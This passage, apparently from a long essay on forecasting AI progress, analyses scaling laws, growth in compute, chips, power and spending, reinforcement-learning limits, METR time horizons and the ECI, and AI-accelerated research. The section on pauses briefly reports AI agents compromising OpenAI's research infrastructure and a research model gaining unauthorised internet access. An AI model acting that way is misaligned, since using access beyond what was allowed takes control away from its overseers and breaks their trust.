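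This argument accounts for many jumps, but not all. In *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective*, Du, Zeng and colleagues (2024) found that performance on several tests stayed at the level of guessing until the pretraining loss fell below a certain value, and then rose, even when the score was continuous. Models of different sizes with the same loss performed about equally well. If that holds generally, a forecaster could extend the loss curve to estimate when a model will cross a threshold, once researchers have located that threshold by watching an earlier model cross it.

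On a multiple-choice test, a model may assign a steadily rising probability to the right answer and still fail, because the probability of a particular wrong answer is rising too. *Why Has Predicting Downstream Capabilities of Frontier AI Models with Scale Remained Elusive?* (Schaeffer, Schoelkopf et al., 2024) showed that these shifts among the wrong answers are much harder to predict from small models. Microsoft AI adds that models usually learn to handle the multiple-choice format only when they are surprisingly large, so these tests are a poor measure of what smaller models know. Even a difference in the invisible characters that mark the end of a line has affected test results. The company therefore judges models during pretraining mostly by their loss on private collections of documents, such as worked solutions to mathematics problems.

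An ability that improves smoothly under the right measure is predictable only if someone chose that measure in advance and small models score above zero on it. Partial credit also isn't enough for some users. Someone who relies on a program to add up invoices needs every digit right, so the sudden rise in exact answers is a real change for them, even if a better measure would have made it predictable.

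### Conditions and their effects

| Condition | Experiment that varied it | What happened to the curve |
|---|---|---|
| Settings suited to each model size | Porian and colleagues | The exponent for the best model size fell from 0.84 to 0.50 |
| Which parameters researchers count | Pearce and Song | The same runs gave 0.74 or 0.49 |
| Selection of useful examples | Sorscher and colleagues | Error in image classifiers fell faster than a power law |
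| Repeated text | Muennighoff and colleagues | Little change for about four passes, then a bend toward flat |
| Lower precision after training | Kumar and colleagues | Loss rose, most of all in models that had seen more text for their size |
| Higher precision in the final layer during RL | Khatri and colleagues | The estimated ceiling rose from 0.52 to 0.61 in one recipe |
| Mix of problems in RL | Cheng and colleagues | Mathematics alone kept climbing; mathematics with programming levelled off |
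| Rating instead of raw game score | Zheng and colleagues | The rating extrapolated much better than the raw score |
| Partial credit instead of exact answers | Schaeffer and colleagues | Many sudden jumps became smooth improvement |

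## The inputs that keep the calendar trend going

Engineers can test a loss curve at any time by training another model, but the calendar trend continues because the AI industry uses far more compute every year, keeps finding better algorithms, and has so far had enough text and training problems to make use of both. If one of these inputs stops growing, the capability trend can slow.

### The inputs and how fast they grow

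Epoch AI publishes most of the figures for the physical inputs. Its *AI data centers* tracks construction through satellite images and permits. Todd's *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* calculates revenue growth at the leading AI companies, excluding Google's Gemini. Space War's *Training compute for notable AI models is doubling roughly every five months* (2026) reports Stanford University's estimate for datasets.

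| Input | Growth per year | Period and source |
|---|---|---|
| Compute for training the leading language models | 5× (90% interval 4× to 6×) | Since 2020; Epoch AI |
| Computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter | 2.5× | Since 2024; Epoch AI |
| Computing power of the largest data center | 3.3× | Since August 2024; Epoch AI |
| Electric power of the largest data center | 2.3× | Since mid-2024; Epoch AI |
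| Capital spending of four large technology companies | 1.8× | 2025 to their plans for 2026 |
| Revenue of leading AI companies | 8× | Early 2026, as an annual rate; Todd |
| Size of text datasets | 2.8× | Stanford's 2025 figure; Space War |
| Algorithmic efficiency | about 3× | Models from 2012 to 2023; Epoch AI |

Research labor and problems with checkable answers also belong on the list, but nobody publishes a comparable growth rate for either. For labor, OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) reports that in mid-August, AI agents in the company's research organization ran for 3.1 eight-hour days for every day that people worked. Before June, agents ran for less time than people worked. These figures measure how much researchers use agents, not how much the agents achieve.

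### What a slowdown in compute would cost

Forecasters often combine compute and algorithms into one quantity, effective compute. If a new training method reaches the old result with a third of the compute, a run that uses it counts as three times its actual size. So

growth in effective compute = growth in compute × gain in efficiency

The next step assumes that ability rises in proportion to the logarithm of effective compute, as in Ho and colleagues' equation. A year's progress is then ln(growth in compute) + ln(gain in efficiency).

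Ho and colleagues' figures imply that compute grows about 4.5-fold a year, which is within Epoch AI's range. With efficiency tripling each year, effective compute grows 13.5-fold, and ln 13.5 is 2.60. If compute only doubled each year and efficiency still tripled, effective compute would grow sixfold, and ln 6 is 1.79. Progress, measured by the logarithm of effective compute, would be 31% slower.

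| Compute growth | Efficiency gain | Effective compute growth | Its logarithm | Change in pace |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4.5× | 3× | 13.5× | 2.60 | |
| 3.3× | 3× | 9.9× | 2.29 | −12% |
| 2.5× | 3× | 7.5× | 2.01 | −23% |
| 2× | 3× | 6× | 1.79 | −31% |
| None | 3× | 3× | 1.10 | −58% |
| 4.5× | 1.5× | 6.75× | 1.91 | −27% |

If the logarithm of the time horizon rises linearly with ability, a 31% slowdown would lengthen a seven-month doubling time to about ten months. That is noticeable, but much smaller than the drop in compute growth that caused it.

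The threefold efficiency gain is the least reliable number here. Epoch AI researchers estimated it in 2024 from models released between 2012 and 2023, with a range of about 1.8-fold to 5.3-fold a year. The same fall in compute growth would slow progress by 39% at the low end of that range and by 26% at the high end. The estimate covers only pretraining, so it leaves out later gains from reinforcement learning.

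The calculation treats compute and algorithms as independent, but many algorithmic improvements are useful only in large training runs. *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?* (Davidson, 2026) gives an example with invented numbers. A design that leaves most of a network idle at each step might be 1.1 times as efficient as an ordinary one at 10^20 operations and four times as efficient at 10^25. If compute stopped growing, developers would also lose some of the efficiency gains, and progress would slow by more than the table shows. Davidson guesses that the effect is small in the companies' own figures, because they probably measure their algorithmic gains every few months, and compute does not grow much in that time.

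### Chips, power and money

The largest training runs have grown faster than the supply of chips. *Global AI computing capacity is doubling every 7 months* (Emberson) estimates that the total capacity of the world's AI chips has grown 3.3-fold a year since 2022. But according to *New global AI computing capacity is doubling every 9 months* (You), the capacity sold each quarter has grown only 2.5-fold a year since 2024, down from about sixfold in 2023. If sales keep growing 2.5-fold a year, growth in total capacity will slow toward that rate, because each year's new chips will soon add more capacity than all earlier chips combined.

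Suppose the largest run now uses 2% of the world's AI chips. If training compute grows fivefold a year and the chip supply 2.5-fold, that share doubles every year and reaches 32% after four years. AI companies also need chips to serve customers and run experiments, so the share would probably stop growing well before that. They can delay the problem by training for longer or getting more calculation out of each chip. Otherwise, growth in training compute will have to slow to about the rate of growth in the chip supply, which would slow progress by roughly a quarter.

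So far the supply shows no clear sign of slowing further. Epoch AI found some evidence that sales growth has weakened since 2024, but it is not statistically significant and may reflect a lull before Nvidia's next generation of chips. Broadcom, which produces Google's AI chips, shipped twice as much computing power in its third fiscal quarter of 2026 as in its second (Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart, 2026, *The Epoch Brief*). Raw computing power also understates how well the newest chips run trained models. Li found in *AI inference capacity grew 4.6× in one year* that the world's capacity to run AI agents grew 4.6-fold while computing power grew 2.6-fold. This capacity matters for reasoning models, which get much of their ability from the compute they use when answering.

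Electric power at the largest sites has grown more slowly than computing power, which implies that computation per watt has grown about 1.4 times a year. AI still uses a lot of power worldwide, an amount Epoch AI compares with New York state's consumption. The data center that Amazon built for Anthropic at New Carlisle has a capacity of about 1.1 gigawatts and cost around $35 billion.

Amazon, Alphabet, Microsoft and Meta plan to spend up to about $740 billion on capital projects in 2026, according to Fortune's *Fears over $828 billion AI capex spending spree* (2026). Tom's Hardware put their 2025 total at about $410 billion. That is about a 1.8-fold increase, while sales of computing power grew about 2.5-fold, presumably because newer chips do more for each dollar. The comparison is rough, since some of the money goes to things other than computing power, but it suggests that if spending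 stayed flat, annual sales of computing power would still grow by about 40%. If training compute grew at that pace too, progress would be about 45% slower.

Spending has also grown faster than what the companies earn. In June, Epoch AI projected that capital spending by these four and Oracle would overtake their operating cash flow in the third quarter of 2026. Lenders and shareholders have to supply any shortfall. In August, after a case study of Anthropic, Epoch AI concluded that financing was unlikely to be the immediate obstacle to growth in compute.

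Fast-growing revenue helps attract the money. Todd found that it grew 3.2-fold in 2024, 4.7-fold in 2025 and at an eightfold annual rate in early 2026. The rate rose because Anthropic, which was growing about tenfold a year while OpenAI grew three- to fourfold, was becoming a larger share of the total. In a later article, *AI wasn't overhyped* (2026), Todd put the two companies' combined annualized revenue at $100 billion by July. That is a small fraction of $740 billion, although the new data centers also serve many other customers. The construction still depends on investors believing that revenue will keep multiplying.

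### Earlier forecasts of a shortage

In *Can AI Scaling Continue Through 2030?* (2024), Sevilla and colleagues at Epoch AI examined whether power, chip production, data and the delays in passing signals between chips would limit scaling. They concluded that a training run of about 2 × 10^29 operations, roughly 10,000 times GPT-4's compute, would probably be feasible by 2030, and that power and chip production would become limits before data or signal delays did.

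The largest run with a public estimate, xAI's Grok 4 from 2025, used about 5 × 10^26 operations, according to Epoch AI. Training runs would reach the 2030 figure in early 2029 if they kept growing fivefold a year, and at the end of 2030 if they grew threefold. If the 2024 estimate was right, compute growth has to slow before the decade ends.

On power, though, the industry has done well against that estimate. Sevilla and colleagues expected single sites of one to five gigawatts by 2030. The record for a single site is 1.1 gigawatts, and if it keeps doubling every ten months, it will reach five in under two years.

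In *Compute scaling will slow down due to increasing lead times*, Edelman and Ho (2025) expected a slowdown for a different reason. Larger projects take longer to build, so companies have to commit money further ahead, before they know how well their previous models will sell, and this would make investors more cautious. The 2026 data only partly fit this. Sales of computing power are growing more slowly than in 2023, but most of that slowdown came before the article appeared. Since then, spending has grown 1.8-fold, and developers still take the largest sites from empty land to operation in under two years.

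### Text and problems with checkable answers

If a developer's use of text grew 2.8-fold a year and it had access to ten times as much good text as it now uses, it would exhaust the supply in a little over two years. Muennighoff and colleagues' experiments suggest that it could then repeat the text about four times with little loss, which would add another 16 months.

Developers have since reduced their dependence on text by using more reinforcement learning, but this requires problems whose answers a computer can check. A computer can run a program's tests or put a proof through a proof checker, but judging a legal brief or a business plan takes an expert. Checking ten million training attempts would cost $1,000 if a computer did it for a hundredth of a cent each, and $100 million if experts charged $10 each.

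Erdil (2025), in *What AI can currently do is not the story*, points out that people once expected computers to do well at clearly specified tasks because programmers could write rules for them. Deep learning changed this, and models now do many things that nobody wrote rules for. Clear specifications still matter, partly because they make it easier to improve a model with reinforcement learning. Erdil therefore includes how hard it is to get a reinforcement learning signal among the things that determine how hard a task is to automate. The calendar trend should be steepest where answers are easy to check, and tasks without that advantage may not improve at the same rate.

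Developers could also scale up reinforcement learning at first with little extra compute, because it was a small part of training. Suppose that pretraining uses 99 units of compute and reinforcement learning uses one. Ten times as much reinforcement learning raises the total only from 100 to 109. The next tenfold increase raises it to 199, and the one after that to 1,099. In *How Well Does RL Scale?* (2025), the philosopher Toby Ord estimated that ten times as much reinforcement learning improved performance as much as letting the finished model use three times as much compute on each answer. On that estimate, further gains require very large increases in total compute once reinforcement learning makes up a large part of it. An online analysis, *METR Time Horizons*, reached a similar conclusion from the time-horizon data. It estimated that time horizons were growing about tenfold a year,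 compared with threefold before 2024, and predicted slower growth in 2026 or 2027.

By November 2026 the slowdown had not shown up in Epoch AI's index. Claude Fable 5.2 scored 174, above the trend for reasoning models, though Bogaart and colleagues warn that this is a single data point. Ord's argument may still hold, because other improvements could have hidden the rising cost.

### Pauses and other decisions

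People can decide to stop some inputs. In July 2026 OpenAI discovered that AI agents had compromised its research infrastructure. On July 20 it shut down the service where its models trained, and later restored it with tighter restrictions. It also paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on the latest models it planned to release.

On August 7 the company further restricted its Astra models because early evidence suggested they might have critical cyberattack abilities. Over the next week, the computing power used for reinforcement learning on Astra-class models fell by 59.2%. Researchers found other uses for the chips, and the computing power for other models rose by 17.2%, which made up for about 85% of the drop. That works out to a fall of only about 2% in the total.

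OpenAI's total compute therefore barely reflected the restriction. But the capability trend follows the best models, so moving compute away from them can slow the trend even when every chip is in use.

OpenAI also stopped training and evaluating its most capable models from September 20 to October 1, after a research model gained limited internet access, according to the company's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026). An eleven-day pause delays progress by about eleven days, which is too short to see on a yearly chart.

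A recurring delay would change the slope. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, suggested waiting perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger model to help build the next one. If such models would otherwise arrive every six months and development stopped for 75 days each time, progress would be about 30% slower. The real effect would be smaller, because developers would get other work done while they waited.

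Many people in the industry want to go more slowly. In July, more than 1,100 employees of AI companies signed the open letter *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), asking the US government to support an international effort on tools for deliberately pacing automated AI development. Amodei called for a slowdown in September, and OpenAI's Sam Altman and Google DeepMind's Demis Hassabis backed the call, according to Axios. But in June Anthropic had said it would slow or pause only if rivals at or near the frontier verifiably did the same, Tom's Hardware reported. This condition is hard to meet, and if one company stops alone, the main effect is to change who leads. A coordinated halt would be the most abrupt way for the trend to break, and forecasters have little more than judgment for estimating how likely it is.

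### AI that speeds up AI research

AI could also steepen the trend by doing more of the research behind its successors. By mid-August, the median OpenAI researcher, ranked by use of AI agents, was using more than $600 worth of AI a day at customer prices. Active experimenters ran more experiments per person that month than in any month since tracking began in January 2025, but OpenAI's supply of compute had also grown a great deal. OpenAI expects overall progress to lag behind such measures because the work that AI cannot do becomes the bottleneck.

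Measures of activity can be very misleading. At Anthropic, engineers contributed about eight times as much code a day in the second quarter of 2026 as in earlier years, but Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* says this figure almost certainly overstates the real gain. In a controlled study in early 2025, METR found that experienced developers took 19% longer on tasks when they could use AI. By February 2026, METR thought AI was likely speeding developers up more than before, but its newer data were only weak evidence of how much.

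The best evidence about the pace of progress itself comes from METR's later work at Anthropic. A small team spent eleven weeks there between August and October 2026, interviewing about fifteen employees and examining data on benchmarks, training compute and staffing. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that, on well-specified tasks, Anthropic was probably improving its models about twice as fast as it did between March 2024 and October 2025. METR would not have been surprised if the true figure were 1.3 or three times. The comparison period already included most of the faster progress that began in 2024.

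The public part of the case rests mainly on Anthropic's own version of the ECI, which had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other analyses of the data gave figures from 1.1 to 2.9. METR got 1.4 when it included models from all developers. Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, or its models may be less tuned to benchmarks than other companies'.

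Models that only Anthropic's staff can use rule out the view that there was a one-off jump at Mythos and the slope is unchanged. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, notes that someone who looked only at public models could argue for that view. Outsiders can therefore be months late in noticing an acceleration.

METR guessed that AI was responsible for about 80% of the current speed-up. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, so readers cannot check this guess. METR was confident that faster growth in training compute was not the cause.

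Doubling the pace of progress takes much more than doubling the pace of research. In Cotra (2026), *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, the argument goes roughly like this:

1. Algorithms supply only part of progress. If their part is s and compute keeps growing at its old rate, they must improve 1 + 1/s times as fast to double the total. In the growth example above, s is ln 3 divided by ln 13.5, or 0.42, which gives 3.4. Cotra estimates 2.5 to 3, and then uses 2 to 3 to allow for uncertainty.
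2. Finding better algorithms takes both labor and compute for experiments. If the two matter equally and compute stays the same, labor must grow by the square of the speed-up, which is 4 to 9 times.
3. Faster research uses up the easier ideas sooner, so the labor needed to keep up the new pace goes on rising. Cotra's rough guess for late 2026 is ten times.

Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, disputes the assumption that research compute stayed the same. A company whose researchers work faster has good reason to give them more compute, and METR ruled out only faster growth in training compute. Tadepalli uses a model in which algorithmic progress is proportional to

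(labor)^0.55 × (research compute)^0.45

If both inputs grew by the same factor, labor would account for 55% of the extra progress. AI's share would then be 55% of METR's 80%, or 44%. Tadepalli also concludes that AI's share is less than half. One could still credit AI indirectly, because the extra compute was worth buying only once researchers could use it. But if research compute matters this much, a shortage of chips would also hold back AI-driven acceleration.

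AI writes most of Google DeepMind's production code, but in October 2026 the company reported no significant speed-up in its AI progress. Its internal capability index had risen at a steady rate, and about 88% of code changes still needed a human to steer or contribute, according to Decrypt's *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet* (2026). The company attributed the above-trend score of its Gemini 4 Argon model to more compute and organizational investment. But in an interview published in late November, Google DeepMind's Koray Kavukcuoglu said AI's help in building its successors was a major factor in recent gains.

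Google's October finding and METR's can both be true, because the two companies may differ in how well they use AI. But Google's finding makes an industry-wide doubling less likely, as does METR's figure of 1.4 for all developers. A large speed-up at one leading developer would still bend the capability trend.

### Ideas that get harder to find

Thorstad (2024), in *Against the singularity hypothesis*, argues that AI's self-improvement will run into diminishing returns. He compares research to fishing in a pond where the easiest fish are caught first and the rest take longer and longer to catch. Drug companies won more than 40 approvals per billion inflation-adjusted dollars of research spending in the 1950s, and fewer than one by the 2000s. The productivity of research on computer chips fell 18-fold between 1971 and 2014, and the industry kept to Moore's law, the regular doubling of transistors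 on a chip, only by adding enormous amounts of labor and money. Thorstad argues that handing the research to AI would not help with this, because the problems themselves get harder.

Thorstad adds that the slowest parts of a process limit its overall speed. If AI speeds up nine-tenths of the work without limit and leaves the rest unchanged, the whole process can go at most ten times faster. Steps such as building a chip factory or a power station are hard to speed up.

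These arguments are strong against Thorstad's target, the idea that machine intelligence will quickly grow by several orders of magnitude. They are weaker against the more modest claim that progress could run at twice its old speed for a year or two, since the limits may lie well beyond that. METR observed no bottleneck or strong diminishing returns that would prevent further acceleration, according to Mowshowitz, but Anthropic redacted the analysis of bottlenecks. Thorstad's warning about local evidence applies here too, because one year of faster growth is little evidence that the pace will last.

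Moore's law continued for more than four decades, even though each improvement took more and more research, because chip companies kept increasing their research effort. If AI is similar, the slope of its trend depends on how fast research effort grows as well as on how large it is. Algorithmic progress would then slow if that effort levelled off, whether it came from people or machines, even if nothing else went wrong.

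### Gradual and sudden failures

| Condition | How it would probably fail | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Electric power and new sites | Gradually and visibly | Building takes a year or more, and satellite images and permits reveal delays |
| Chips | Gradually and visibly, except in a war or embargo | Companies report sales every quarter, but a government can block deliveries overnight |
| Revenue | Gradually and visibly | Growth would slow over several quarters |
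| Outside financing | Possibly suddenly | Lenders and shareholders can lose confidence at the same time |
| Fresh text | Gradually, out of sight | Repeated text loses its value little by little, but developers do not publish their stocks |
| New ideas | Gradually, out of sight | Productivity falls over years, and companies keep their methods secret |
| Reinforcement learning on checkable problems | Possibly suddenly | A recipe can approach its ceiling although early results look healthy |
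| Permission to train | Suddenly | A company or government can order a halt in a day |

The conditions that could suddenly fail depend on a small number of people. Five technology companies held about 71% of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, up from 63% in early 2024, and 72% of the compute delivered since 2022 went to the United States. A change of plans by a few companies or the US government could therefore affect most of the industry at once.

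Even if chip deliveries stopped tomorrow, the capability trend might not bend for a year or more, because the installed chips would keep working and developers could keep enlarging their biggest training runs for a while by taking compute from other uses. An order to halt large training runs would affect the trend sooner, because developers could not make up for it by moving compute. The public trend could then keep rising for only a few months, as companies released models they had already trained.

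## The benchmark record from 2022 to 2026

The two main series that track AI ability, the ECI and METR's time horizon, began to rise faster in 2024, while AI companies were multiplying their spending on compute and research. By late 2026 neither series had slowed again. Forecasters who predicted a plateau during these years have been wrong so far, as have most of those who extended the older, slower trend.

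### Eight curves tested on later models

The most careful comparison of possible trends is Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026), published in April. The researchers used four measures of ability:

- the ECI, extended back to GPT-3.5 in March 2022
- METR's 50% time horizon, as a logarithm, so that steady doubling appears as a straight line
- an index that Epoch AI built from several mathematics benchmarks
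- an index that it built from WeirdML V2, a set of machine-learning problems that models solve by writing code

They fitted eight curves to each measure. In the formulas below, y is the score, t is the number of years since the first model in the data, and the other letters are constants.

| Curve | Formula | Meaning |
|---|---|---|
| Single line | a + bt | Constant pace |
| Reasoning split | Two separate lines | One pace for ordinary models and another for reasoning models, with a possible jump between them |
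| Bent line | One line, or two that meet | At most one change of pace, with no jump |
| Log-augmented line | a + t(b + c ln t) | The pace rises, but ever more slowly |
| Quadratic | a + bt + ct² | The pace rises by the same amount each year |
| Power law | a + b(t + t₀)^p, with p above 1 | The pace rises, quickly or slowly depending on p |
| Exponential | a + b·e^(ct) | The pace rises by the same percentage each year |
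| Hyperbola | a + b/(t₀ − t) | The score becomes infinite at time t₀ |

A curve with more adjustable constants usually fits past data more closely, so the researchers scored each curve on models left out of the fit. For the ECI, they first fitted the curves to models released up to June 2024 and predicted the scores of later ones. They then added the next model, refitted the curves, and predicted again, repeating this until the end of the data. Their main measure was the root mean square error (the square root of the average squared miss) over the six months after each cutoff. They chose the six-month window in advance because a shorter one would hardly be a forecast and a longer one would leave too little data for the test.

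The main analysis included only models that beat all earlier ones. Companies now release models more often, which can make progress look faster than it is. The researchers therefore repeated the analysis with three other ways of preparing the data, such as interpolating between record-holders so that every day counted equally. All four versions gave the same broad conclusions.

Progress on the ECI, the time horizon and the mathematics index sped up compared with a single line from 2023 onward. The reasoning split, in which reasoning models start with a one-off jump and then improve two to three times as fast as ordinary models, predicted these three measures best, but several accelerating curves did almost as well. To test this ranking, the researchers dropped one model at a time, or a tenth of the days, and counted any curve that did better than the reasoning split in at least 5% of these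 trials as also among the best. By that standard they could not settle on one curve or one growth rate. Long-range forecasts therefore remain uncertain, since the reasoning split implies the same gain every year, while the hyperbola implies infinite ability on a particular date.

The reasoning split also benefits from hindsight, since nobody could have drawn it in August 2024, before any company had released a reasoning model. The bent line and the reasoning split could have revealed a slower pace, but none of the eight curves levels off, as an S-curve would. The study is therefore good evidence of an acceleration but provides little evidence about a future ceiling.

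On WeirdML, a single line did best. Epoch AI suggests that this is because models get only five attempts to submit working code and cannot use outside tools, which is not what developers have been training for. The other three measures mostly cover programming and mathematics, where computers can check answers and reinforcement learning works well. Progress on WeirdML may also have sped up without showing in the data, which include only about a year of models from before reasoning models. I would not rely heavily on one exception, but METR's latest tests fit the first explanation. Models were weaker at tasks requiring judgment than at coding, Newsroom America reported. The old, slower pace may still apply to work that is hard to check.

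### The ECI before and after reasoning models

In September 2026 Epoch AI published updated trend lines for the ECI. Among non-reasoning models, the record rose by 6 points a year between GPT-4 in March 2023 and GPT-4.5 in February 2025. Among reasoning models, it rose by 14 points a year between o1-mini in September 2024 and Claude Fable 5 in June 2026.

When OpenAI released o1-mini, the reasoning line was 4.7 points above the ordinary one, or about nine months of progress at the old pace. The reasoning line's steeper slope soon mattered more than this jump. At 6 points a year, the ordinary line would not have reached Claude Fable 5's score until about May 2029, almost three years after the model did.

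The jump may also explain why Ho and colleagues dated the acceleration to April 2024, five months before the first reasoning model. They fitted two line segments that had to meet, so their fit could not include a jump. Epoch AI's two lines, extended backward, cross in early February 2024. A method that forces the lines to meet will therefore tend to put the bend well before the jump, even if reasoning models caused the whole change.

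| Record-holder | Release | ECI | Reasoning line at the time |
|---|---|---|---|
| o1-mini | September 2024 | 136.6 | 137.3 |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 150.0 | 150.1 |
| GPT-5.2 Pro | December 2025 | 155.1 | 155.0 |
| GPT-5.5 Pro | April 2026 | 161.7 | 160.1 |
| Claude Fable 5 | June 2026 | 162.5 | 162.0 |
| GPT-6 Astra | September 2026 | 166 | 165 to 166 |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | By mid-November 2026 | 174 | 168 |

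Epoch AI fitted the reasoning line to models released up to June 2026, so only the last two rows are an out-of-sample test. Lee's *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* reports a score of 166 for GPT-6 Astra, which is almost exactly on the line. Claude Fable 5.2 was about 6 points above the line, at the upper edge of Epoch AI's 90% prediction interval for mid-November, which ran from about 164.5 to 174. If the line still holds, about one model in twenty should score that far above it. Epoch AI calculated the interval by refitting the line to 500 resampled versions of the data and allowing for the usual scatter around it. Like most such intervals, it assumes that the line continues.

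Small differences between scores mean little. Gemini 3 Pro was 2 points ahead of GPT-5.2 in an earlier Epoch AI table that ended with models from December 2025, but slightly behind it in the September table. *Updating the ECI methodology to use a Bayesian model* (Barry, 2026) describes a change in how Epoch AI calculates the index, so the newest scores may not be on quite the same scale as the line. A 6-point gap is still large enough to deserve attention.

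The public scores may also help explain why METR's estimate of the speed-up since October 2025 was larger for Anthropic (1.9 times) than for all developers (1.4 times). In September 2025 Anthropic's best model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, scored 146.9, about 5 points below the reasoning line. By June 2026 Claude Fable 5 was slightly above it. Anthropic was catching up with OpenAI as well as advancing the frontier, so its scores rose faster than the industry's record.

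A single index also hides differences between subjects. According to Lee, GPT-6 Astra set a record of 170 on the mathematics version of the ECI but scored 164 on the software engineering version, behind Claude Fable 5.1's 167. A forecaster who cares about programming could reasonably conclude that Astra had not advanced the record.

### METR's doubling times

METR's series has followed a similar course, but each revision of the tasks makes it harder to compare years. The original March 2025 data gave a doubling time of about seven months since 2019. METR also noted then that the pace might have risen in 2024, to a doubling every three to five months. That suggestion was based on only six models, and most people who quoted the paper used the seven-month figure.

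METR added longer tasks in its January 2026 revision, *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026), and warns that the trend is somewhat sensitive to which tasks are in the set. METR did not retest models from before 2023, so a line covering the whole period has to combine old and new measurements. It had also timed people on only 5 of the 31 tasks longer than eight hours, and relied on estimates for the rest. If those estimates were twice as long as they should be, the best models' horizons could also appear twice as long as they should, with no matching error for the earliest models.

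Even so, the revision made the faster pace much harder to dismiss, and the LessWrong post *METR time horizons now 10x year* used it to calculate tenfold annual growth.

*AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) presented METR's next update, with much longer tasks, on November 20. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) relays The Information's report that the doubling time is now roughly 3.6 months and GPT-6 Astra and other recent models can finish tasks that take a person about a work week. Some November articles contrasted the 3.6-month figure with an earlier one of four months, which must refer to recent models, since the figure for the whole period from 2019 was seven months.

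| Doubling time | Growth per year | Time to get from a work week (40 hours) to a work month (167 hours) |
|---|---|---|
| 7 months | 3.3× | 14 months |
| 4 months | 8× | 8 months |
| 3.6 months | 10× | 7 months |

The doubling time has held up better under reanalysis than the horizons. In *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, ErnestScribbler (2026) allowed for uncertainty in how long people take on each task, which METR's analysis treats as exactly known. Doubling times changed by less than 10% in every variation. A systematic error in human times as large as the spread between people could move the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction, and counting people's failed attempts raised them by 28% to 47%. The doubling time barely changes because multiplying every horizon by the same number shifts the trend line without changing its slope. An error that grows with task length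 would change the slope, however. ErnestScribbler could not test whether METR had assigned stronger people to the harder tasks. If it had, the human times for those tasks would be too short, and horizons would be growing faster than METR's chart shows.

In its earlier analysis, Epoch AI found that growth in the ECI sped up by 90% in April 2024, while growth in METR's time horizon sped up by only 40%, in October. The flat stretch that Fithian found between 2 and 30 human minutes could account for some of the gap. GPT-4 had a horizon of about 4 minutes in March 2023, and o1 reached 39 minutes in December 2024. Most of that rise was within the flat stretch, so the chart probably overstates progress in those years and understates the acceleration afterwards. Fithian does not dispute that the horizons grew exponentially. The statistical model that estimates them does not use release dates, so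 the trend cannot be an assumption built into the model.

### An S-curve with its midpoint in June 2025

An exponential and an S-curve look alike until the S-curve approaches its midpoint, so one can always ask whether the midpoint has just passed. Ge, Bastani and Bastani (2026), in *Are AI Capabilities Increasing Exponentially?*, argued in February 2026 that it probably had. They took METR's horizons for 15 record-setting models, from GPT-2 to GPT-5.1 Codex Max, and fitted the curve

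h = γ × σ(δ₁d + δ₂)

Here h is the horizon, d is the release date, σ is the logistic function, and γ, δ₁ and δ₂ are fitted constants. The curve's inflection point, where growth in hours begins to slow, is June 6, 2025. The curve's mean squared error was 27, compared with 340 for METR's exponential.

This comparison unfairly favors the S-curve, as Ge and colleagues acknowledge. They fitted their curve by minimizing errors in the horizon itself, while METR minimized errors in its logarithm. On Ge and colleagues' measure, a 4-minute error counts the same for GPT-4, where it doubles the 4-minute horizon, as for GPT-5, where it is only 3% of the 137-minute horizon. The results therefore depend almost entirely on the models with the longest horizons, and a curve fitted to that measure will nearly always score better on it.

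A fairer test is to work out the curve's ceiling and see whether later models stayed under it. The steps are as follows:

1. As the date goes on, σ approaches 1, so the horizon approaches γ. That is the ceiling.
2. At the inflection point σ is exactly ½, so the horizon there is γ/2. The ceiling is twice the horizon at the inflection point.
3. GPT-5 came out two months after the inflection point, with a horizon of 137 minutes. The curve is always rising, so if it passes close to GPT-5, its value in June was below 137 minutes.
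4. The ceiling is therefore below 274 minutes, or about 4.6 hours.
5. The curve might miss GPT-5 somewhat. With 15 models and a mean squared error of 27 (in minutes squared), the squared errors add up to about 411. Even if GPT-5 accounted for all of that, the miss would be about 20 minutes, and the ceiling would still be below 5.3 hours.

The table compares this ceiling with two exponentials that start from GPT-5's 137 minutes. The figures are 50% horizons in hours.

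| Model | Doubling every 7 months | Doubling every 4 months | S-curve | METR's result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 (November 2025) | 3.3 | 4.2 | Below 4.6 | 4.8 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 (February 2026) | 4.1 | 6.4 | Below 4.6 | 12 (5.3 to 66) |
| GPT-6 Astra (September 2026) | 8 | 21 | Below 4.6 | About a work week |

AXRP's *David Rein on METR Time Horizons* (2026) gives the figure for Claude Opus 4.5, which METR had published seven weeks before the S-curve paper appeared. That model was not among the 15, and its horizon was already slightly above the likely ceiling. This alone would prove little, because a single horizon estimate is uncertain. But for Claude Opus 4.6, the bottom of the confidence interval was about as high as the most generous ceiling. GPT-6 Astra's result comes from METR's newer tasks, so it isn't strictly comparable, but a difference in tasks could hardly explain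 a gap of eightfold or more.

The S-curve with a midpoint in June 2025 was wrong. The seven-month exponential was also much too low, and the four-month one was closest. METR had distrusted S-curve fits because, when the data cover only the early part of the curve, small differences in them can produce "wildly different asymptotes", meaning ceilings. Kwa and colleagues had fitted an S-curve to slightly older data, and its inflection point was far in the future rather than around June 2025.

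Ge and colleagues offered the S-curve as a plausible alternative, not a firm forecast, and asked for this kind of check once more data arrived. Their broader warning about in-sample fits was sound. METR's exponential explained 98% of the variation in its data, but people who extended it underestimated the pace that followed.

### Waves of improvement

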